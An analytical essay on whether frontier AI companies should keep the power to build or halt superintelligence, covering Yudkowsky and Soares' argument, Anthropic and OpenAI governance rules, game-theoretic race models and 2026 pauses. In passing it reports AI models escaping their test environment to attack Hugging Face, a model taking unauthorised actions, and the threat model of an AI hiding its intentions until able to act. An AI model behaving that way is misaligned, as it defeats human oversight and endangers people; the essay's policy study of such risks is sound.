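# Should AI companies keep the power to build or halt superintelligence?

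## The claim, and the decisions it is about

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these frontier developers. Their executives decide what to train, what to release and when to stop, within limits that governments have only begun to set.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect humanity to go extinct if AI companies keep the power to build or halt superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against building superintelligence. They make the claim about AI companies most bluntly in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling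 AI Companies “No”*, a short page of advice to policymakers in the book's online supplement. If AI companies keep the authority to destroy the world, they write, "then the world ends on full automatic". They conclude that any workable plan needs a step that strips the companies of their "unfettered power to build doomsday devices".

The talk of doomsday devices rests on the book's thesis that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky (2026) restated the reasoning in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. To make a modern AI, engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, and the resulting system does things that nobody chose. Ways of controlling it that work while it is weak will probably fail once it is far smarter than its makers. Engineers normally learn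 about such failures by trial and error, but here one bad enough error would leave nobody to try again, and a capable AI may hide its intentions until it is ready to act. It needn't hate anyone to cause extinction. In the book's scenario, as summarised in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, the AI consumes the planet's resources to power itself, and organic life dies out as a result. The thesis is contested, and Kraus (2025), who reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, found its case far from closed. Still, even a modest chance of extinction would be reason enough for people much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares to care who holds the decision.

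### No veto, no vote, no free hand

The advice to policymakers reads as one argument, but it contains three demands, and they differ a good deal in strength.

One version of the claim is that companies should have no veto over a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a plan for avoiding death by superintelligence is not a plan at all if it would fail when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the head of Google, or the people behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek refused to go along with it. This is a fairly modest demand, because it covers only decisions to stop and requires only that a company's refusal not settle the matter. Companies could still sit on the deciding body, argue their case and vote, but they could be outvoted. Other industries already accept this limit. An airline, for example, can't block a regulator's order to ground its planes.

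Yudkowsky and Soares also say something has gone wrong if the companies get a vote "for any reason". That rules out much more, including an industry seat on a licensing board or an agreement whose terms the companies help settle. They close with even broader advice, that policymakers who accept the danger shouldn't give the heads of AI companies "any sway".

Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception in a note. They say a policymaker who needs a lab leader's input should probably ask Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom they call the "least bad option". They hold this view with low confidence and mean it only as a comparison with the other lab heads. They would much rather see governments consult independent researchers, outside scientists and business leaders with no stake in the race, along with specialists in chips, datacentres and the monitoring of foreign actors. Their position seems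 to be that companies may supply information but get no share in the decision. That separation may be hard to maintain in practice, because developers know more about their own models than anyone else does, and a government that depends on them for facts gives them some influence over the decision, even if it doesn't intend to.

The remaining demand, that companies lose their "unfettered" power, concerns building rather than stopping. Taken literally, it is the weakest of the demands, because any binding restriction would meet it, even a duty to file a safety report and wait thirty days. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that companies must not keep the *authority to choose*, and a developer under that duty would still choose. A rule would end that choice only if it made someone else's consent necessary, such as by requiring the developer to get a licence before it may act. The company would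 then have lost its unilateral authority, the power to decide alone, though it might still get most of the licences it applied for.

Companies with no vote would also have no veto, but otherwise one demand can be met without another. If a government held an emergency power to shut down training over the companies' objections, they would have no veto over a halt, but they could build whatever they liked until the government used that power. If every large training run required a licence, but an international agreement to end such runs still needed the companies' signatures, they would keep their veto even though they could no longer build freely. The sentence about the world ending "on full automatic" is about the authority to build, so an argument over whether Altman belongs at the negotiating table doesn't settle it either way.

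The policy that Yudkowsky and Soares want would satisfy all three demands. Yudkowsky describes it as a worldwide law against advancing AI capabilities any further, with the specialised chips kept in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky telling the New York Times that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than most and some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better, but that the law should treat them all alike. Someone who finds a worldwide ban excessive can still think that companies should have no veto, or that they should need a licence.

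The heads of these companies also have less authority than it might seem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might well replace him, and that if OpenAI did close, a competitor would carry on. So although any one company can go ahead without the others' agreement, it can't make them stop.

### Who decides inside a company

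A developer would probably build superintelligence through a long series of smaller decisions, not a single decision on a particular day. Each is a decision point, a moment at which someone can let development continue or stop it. Under the rules Anthropic and OpenAI have published, senior executives make nearly all of these decisions on the advice of their staff, while the board observes. Other developers may assign these roles differently.

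Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models and the measures against them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development and release plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors, hear about the decision afterwards.

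If Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers' AI already poses, and that argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary on an earlier version of the policy, put the trigger lower, at a decision "partly based" on such reasoning. The difference matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes judging whether the argument played a major role. If so, one of the two people the clause restrains also decides when it applies.

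At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI said when it introduced the framework that the group's guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions". Some of this may no longer hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, and Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models.

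*Starting to train.* In pretraining a model learns from an enormous body of text, and in reinforcement learning it then practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Executives can hold back either stage. In 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and Anthropic delayed a pretraining run. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans. OpenAI's framework covers this decision in less detail. Most of its safeguards apply at deployment, and only a model that reaches the highest danger level, Critical, needs the full set during development. Below that level, leadership presumably decides whether to start a run as it decides on other large expenses, based on budgets and research plans.

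A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Much of that internal use now goes into AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is starting to happen across the industry. A model can therefore shape its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists, and a rule that takes effect only at release would not cover this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) permits approval for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must document why it thinks so, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Anthropic's executives also make their decision before the company has to explain it publicly. Once they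 determine that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any the company has publicly analysed, they have thirty days to publish an analysis.

*Release.* This decision involves the most procedure. If an OpenAI model crosses the lower of the framework's two danger levels, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. Leadership then decides. At Anthropic, the same two people decide as before, and the company publishes a risk analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. Anthropic also plans to have outside reviewers examine its Risk Reports. They may criticise a report publicly but can't block a model's release.

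*Sharing or securing the weights.* A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so a company that publishes its weights or has them stolen can't undo the release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. Security staff guard the weights day to day, under rules that executives approve. OpenAI lists encryption, logging and approval by more than one person among its controls on unreleased weights. Anthropic recommends stricter controls across the industry once AI can automate AI research, so that not even a company's chief executive can get around its rules on internal use.

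Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical capability is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic commits to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In cases that its commitments don't cover, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Either way, the same few executives make the choice. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI didn't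 need any outsider's consent to pause, and its framework didn't give any outsider the power to order a pause.

Boards have some control over these decisions. Anthropic's board, for example, must approve any change to the policy. But a board is part of the company, and the company keeps its authority if it can rewrite the rules that limit it.

### Pacing, pausing, halting, prohibiting

People who want AI development to go slower use these four words loosely, and some of the disagreement between them is about vocabulary.

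Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Training continues, companies take the time they need to make their models safe, and embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access) check that they do. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the term more broadly for any measure that moderates when AI above a given capability level arrives, including a temporary pause.

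One of the group's proposals could produce either pacing or a pause, depending on the numbers chosen. A government could require each company to spend a minimum share of its computing power on running existing models for outside customers. If that share were 70 percent, and another 25 percent had to go to safety research that the company must publish, 5 percent would be left for making models more capable. Progress would slow but continue, which is pacing. If the customers' share were 100 percent, the company would have no computing power left to train frontier models. That would be a pause, though not quite a complete one, since engineers could still find more efficient ways to run the models they have.

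Pacing can be voluntary or compulsory, and more or less predictable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

A pause is a stop meant to be temporary, and pauses differ in which activity stops and who stops it. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are compatible because the delay affected one stage of one company's next model, while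 he objects to stopping the whole field. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a broader pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown.

A halt includes no provision for restarting, so anyone who wants to resume development has to make the case for it. Yudkowsky and Soares call for this kind of halt, coordinated globally, in the race to superintelligence. OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" is closer to a pause, because the company itself writes the missing safeguard standards and can then continue.

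To prohibit something is to make it illegal for everyone the law covers, with penalties or force to back the ban. Developers could agree to halt without any law. A legislature could prohibit superintelligence without restricting work on weaker AI. Yudkowsky wants the prohibition to apply in every country because he thinks a superintelligence built abroad would be just as deadly as one built at home.

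The terms "pacing", "pausing" and "halting" describe the speed of development but don't specify who controls it. Anthropic kept its full authority when it delayed, because its executives chose six weeks and could have chosen two, or none. Conversely, a licensing agency could take the decision away from every developer and still approve every training run without delay.

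## Does company control make disaster automatic?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out the reasoning behind "full automatic" as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A superintelligence built soon, with anything like current methods, would be a catastrophe.
2. Several companies can build one, or will be able to before long.
3. Each of them has strong reasons to go on, even if its leaders are worried.
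4. A leader who stops makes no difference, because the company finds a new leader or a rival overtakes it.

If all four hold and the companies keep the decision, one of them builds superintelligence and catastrophe follows.

The claim that disaster is automatic depends on the fourth premise. The other three imply that disaster is likely, but people do sometimes resist strong incentives, so a lot would still depend on the character of a few executives. The fourth makes their character irrelevant. Its part about rivals would be enough to show this without the part about replacement, since a board that keeps a cautious chief executive achieves little if another company carries on. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares name Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as possible successors if OpenAI closed, and then add "some other company or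 nation". So on their own view, taking the decision away from companies isn't enough, because everyone would still die if a government then built superintelligence itself.

Fear of rivals is one reason people worried about superintelligence keep trying to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares report hearing of people who founded frontier AI companies because they were too scared of Demis Hassabis to let him build it first. A developer might also go ahead because it wrongly believes its system is safe. Rivalry and error call for different remedies, and each has a well-known formal model.

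### Rivals who cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

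A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all teams choose the same safety level and each wins 1/n of the time. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it has also made its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

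s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, teams take full precautions and the chance is zero.

Extra teams increase the danger because each one expects to win less often, and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Extra information increases it too. If teams know only their own capabilities, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning. The weakest teams therefore take the biggest risks. If teams also know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by taking fewer precautions to pass it. With a lead of Δ in capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes few precautions when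 it has a close rival.

Those equations give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams generally increases the risk, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. This is because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win.

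The model supports the claim that rivalry pushes developers towards danger. Disaster isn't automatic in the model, though, since the risk is zero under some conditions. The model can't show whether stopping would help, because it assumes that somebody always builds the AI and lets the teams choose only how carefully to do it.

### Careful developers who disagree

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use a model without any rivalry. Each agent wants only the common good and can launch an initiative alone. Each estimates the initiative's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, the most optimistic agent decides the outcome for everybody, and the more agents there are, the more optimistic that agent is likely to be. One of their examples is Thomas Austin,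 who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

If each of n agents independently makes this mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that building superintelligence would be a disaster, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it's safe and building it. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If one of the five gives up its ability to build, the chance falls only to about 34%.

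If a single gatekeeper decides in the developers' place, the chance of disaster is the gatekeeper's own error rate, so the change helps only if the gatekeeper errs less than 41% of the time. That standard is easy to meet, though a body with that much power brings dangers of its own. A licensing agency that only rules on applications is safer, because disaster then requires both a developer who wants to build and an agency that wrongly approves. If the agency also errs 10% of the time, independently of the developers, the chance of disaster is about 4%.

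A majority vote among the five developers would do better still, because three of them would have to make the same mistake at once, which has a chance of under 1%. This figure is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want companies to have no vote, than it seems. It assumes that the voters are a fair sample of informed opinion, and AI developers aren't. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake an initiative only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. Scientists who thought superintelligence too dangerous to build presumably didn't found companies to build it, so they wouldn't be among the five.

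The arithmetic favours Yudkowsky and Soares when applied in reverse. If a worldwide halt needed all five companies to agree, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the halt would fail 41% of the time. Even someone who thinks well of the companies therefore has a good reason to deny them a veto.

All of these figures assume independent errors, but real developers probably make many of the same mistakes because they hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and run similar tests. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that somebody builds would be 10% however many developers there were, and one developer's abstention would change nothing. If they shared a single mistake half the time and erred independently the other half, the chance would be about 25%. So correlation reduces the risk from having many developers, but it also weakens the remedies. An agency that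 relies on the developers' own test results will tend to approve the projects that the developers have misjudged.

Commercial pressure makes every developer more likely to err, which is worse than making their errors correlated. If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of wrongly deciding to build, the chance that at least one builds is 83%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse afflicts only naive agents who ignore their situation, and that sensible people can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a rational agent would demand a larger expected benefit before acting, and they calculate how much larger it should be for a given number of agents. That correction seems a lot to expect of a company whose investors reward optimism. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people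 who act without permission have done the world more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this may be true of the past, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. But on the premise at issue here, the world could not survive one bad superintelligence the way it could survive an occasional bad leak.

### What happens when one developer stops

Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of killing everyone if it builds superintelligence, and is certain that if it stops, a rival will build it with the same risk. The developer has a 70% chance of surviving either way, but gets the prize only if it goes ahead. Going ahead is therefore better for the developer, and would still be better if the risk were 60% or 90%.

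Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this result in a fuller model of a race already under way. Because the catastrophe would hit both players equally, the harm cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. This is the best formal support for the claim that stopping is futile.

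However, it makes the strong assumptions that the rival is coming regardless and that whoever finishes second gets almost nothing. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan also finds that heavy enough liability, or a rule that shares the winner's prize, would eliminate the suicide region. So companies could, in principle, keep the power to decide and make better decisions.

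Whether a rival really is coming regardless may depend on what it sees the other developer do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Profits rise at rate α with a firm's own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster strikes firms that race past the safety line:

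- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would be better off if they held back together, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. Much then depends on what each expects the other to do.

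A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern. When two developers both work safely, each expects 59 points. If one switches to unsafe work, it expects 121.6, provided no disaster wipes it out, so switching gives the higher expected score until the risk of disaster reaches about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, neither developer gains by switching alone, whether both work safely or both work unsafely. Above 92%, safe work is better even against an unsafe rival.

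These results make it difficult to hold all four premises together. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone and the developers know it, stopping is usually in their own interest, and the pressure to go on disappears. The argument is therefore strongest when the danger is great but the developers think it is modest, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. The unilateralist's curse also implies that the people who go ahead will be the ones who underestimate the danger.

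Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can't see whether their rivals have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when monitoring is very noisy, news that one firm has stopped arrives too late for the other to respond in kind. It can then be stable for neither firm ever to stop, which makes disaster certain. This is the closest any of these models comes to automatic disaster, and accurate monitoring removes the outcome. In their other paper, restraint at intermediate risk also breaks down if there is a long enough delay before rivals can see a firm's internal models, because the firm can build up a lead in secret.

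This seems to contradict the race model, in which information makes everyone less safe. Teams in the race model choose once and can't react, so news of a close rival can only push them to take more risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Real developers do change course as they go, so Fudenberg and Koh's model looks closer to the truth, but only if developers can see inside one another's companies.

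*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer's restraint achieves, using a model with illustrative numbers. Three labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs devote 50%, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the share that best served their joint interests, they would devote 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. If only one lab adopted that share, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

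Stopping reduces the danger somewhat in Gan's model, but most of it remains. Adding labs makes each of them race harder. If the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, the risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four.

None of these models includes a government that might react, and some opponents of the race think the whole purpose of stopping is to provoke a reaction. Suppose a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down and announced that its product might kill everyone and that nobody knew how to make it safe. Politicians could hardly ignore that, and companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did would lose part of their excuse for continuing. Sceptics reply that the public might see only a loss-making business with an elaborate excuse for failing.

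In the five-developer example, one shutdown lowers the chance that somebody builds superintelligence from 41% to 34%. If it also had a one in five chance of persuading governments to stop the other developers, the chance would fall to about 28%, roughly doubling the benefit. This is a good reason to reject the claim that a lab leader has little power to make things better, but it does little to justify company control, because the shutdown works mainly by getting governments to take the decision away from the other companies. The claim that a cautious leader loses the job is also too strong as a general rule. Altman and Amodei both ordered pauses in 2026 and kept their jobs, although investors would tolerate a pause of weeks much more readily than the closure of the company.

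### The race to the top

Amodei disputes the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train their models, whether they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Part of the reason for founding Anthropic was a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company behaves responsibly and market pressure leads its rivals to do the same. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. If he is right, competition partly promotes safety, and a careful developer that quit the race would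 lose its good influence on rivals.

This argument is probably partly right. In a critique titled *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practice, and that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead to use for making its most capable AI safe.

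Gan's model suggests why good practice might spread without solving the problem. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%. A rival can copy a testing method and keep its place in the race, but copying a long delay could put it behind, and if the safety problem is hard, delay matters most.

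Amodei also relies on the claim that stopping is futile. One of his reasons for building AI, he said in September 2026, is that holding back "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This applies the argument about rivals to countries. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over how dangerous a carefully built system would be, and the race to the top can't settle that. Care may be enough if it makes the risk very small, but if nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence, companies can compete to be the most careful and all still fail. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. By his reasoning about rivals, it would then need a law to make the others stop too, and he has since asked for legislation.

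### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Some critics dispute the argument's first step, that companies can build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport says that nobody knows how to create a machine too capable for humans to control, that doing so may be impossible, and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. Newport also dismisses the idea that AI will design its own successors as an old Silicon Valley trope.

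The pace of progress makes it hard to rely on superintelligence being far away. One reader answered Newport by pointing to ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language. The best models scored no more than 2% on it early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Models also now do a good deal of the research behind their successors. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but a policy that is safe only if it's far away depends heavily on an uncertain forecast.

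Newport still wants governments to intervene, arguing that people become careless when they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race. In Newport's view, OpenAI's staff probably used this belief to excuse the reckless experiment that led to its models' attack on Hugging Face. So someone can deny that superintelligence is possible and still conclude that these companies need outside control, but this argument supports ordinary safety regulation rather than a worldwide ban.

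*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes a more political objection. It argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it, and that the warnings make them look like reluctant but indispensable guardians. Meanwhile, it says, attention drifts away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. This is a fair criticism of any executive who argues that the technology is extremely dangerous and that his own company should therefore build it. It works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to take the technology away from the companies altogether. The warnings could also be true even if they serve the companies' interests. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who doesn't run an AI company, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

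Yudkowsky and Soares claim that disaster follows if companies keep the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies have reason to do. This does not contradict their conditional claim, and Karpf comes close to agreeing with it, describing a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share as a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

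### If the risk is 10%

Few experts share Yudkowsky's near certainty. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction.

If one company builds one superintelligence with a 10% risk of catastrophe, humanity survives nine times out of ten, so the claim that "the world ends on full automatic" is false. The risk rises if several companies build their own. Five systems, each with an independent 10% risk, give the same 41% chance of at least one catastrophe as before. However, the risks might not be independent, and the first system, if safe, might help contain the others.

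The pressure to race, on the other hand, gets stronger. In the two-developer game, unsafe work is the only stable choice at any risk below about 52%. Gan's model gives a similar result. With a 25% risk of catastrophe, one month of delay at racing speed lowers the total hazard by 1.7 percentage points, which scales down to about 0.6 points at a 10% risk. A lab deciding alone would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.75 points, even with no prize for winning, so it won't slow down. Three labs deciding together would accept 0.25 points, so they would slow down. Even at a 10% risk, then, companies that decide separately go faster than is in their joint interest, even before counting the public's interests.

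Agreements are also fragile at this level of risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that could share the benefits of AI or race for all of them, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if they race. Suppose sharing is worth 1 to each state, winning is worth 1.5 and losing is worth nothing. A state that breaks the agreement can expect 0.9 × 1.5 times its chance of winning, so it should break the agreement only if it is about 74% sure of winning. If winning is worth 2, 56% is enough.

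Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% risk from racing and find that the outcome depends on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with losing the race. If both states think it would be bad enough, they pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be less bad, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. When the two are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear the technology, both race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

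A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. No other industry is allowed to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Developers share the danger with everyone else but keep much of the reward, and if each can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The case against letting a single company decide to build superintelligence or veto a halt therefore holds at a 10% risk and doesn't require near certainty of disaster.

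The case for a permanent ban is weaker if superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone than if it would almost certainly do so. When disaster is almost certain, refusing permission gives up nothing, so the ideal gatekeeper always refuses. At 10%, superintelligence would probably turn out well, and each year of refusal also delays any medical and economic benefits. Someone who accepts the 10% figure therefore needs a gatekeeper that can tell safe projects from dangerous ones and will sometimes grant permission.

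## What companies have done with the decision so far

For now, AI companies decide for themselves whether to proceed with their own models, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided several times not to. Those decisions are better evidence of how companies use their discretion than any mathematical model with invented numbers, though they cover only two companies and about five months. In every case, the company could reverse its decision without an outsider's consent.

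| Company, 2026 | What it held back | For how long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | None disclosed |
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and the riskiest reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some of it | About 150 product engineers moved to other work |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of its work on the model Astra | Not stated | A slower release |
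| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | No end date announced | "A real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but a successor came out in November | An October launch |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Somewhat slower research |

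### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled model

The July pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI committed to pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The August pause tested OpenAI's written promise to halt development at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it knew what safeguards would be adequate. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach that level, and it slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described work on securing its research environments, monitoring its models' written reasoning more widely and improving alignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards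 for release. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step.

So the promise had some force. But on 10 August, three weeks before it had settled how dangerous Astra was, OpenAI was already saying it would eventually release the model (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). It was also rewriting the promise. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it, chose the remedy and was redrafting the rule at the same time, so an outsider would have had trouble telling whether it was acting honestly.

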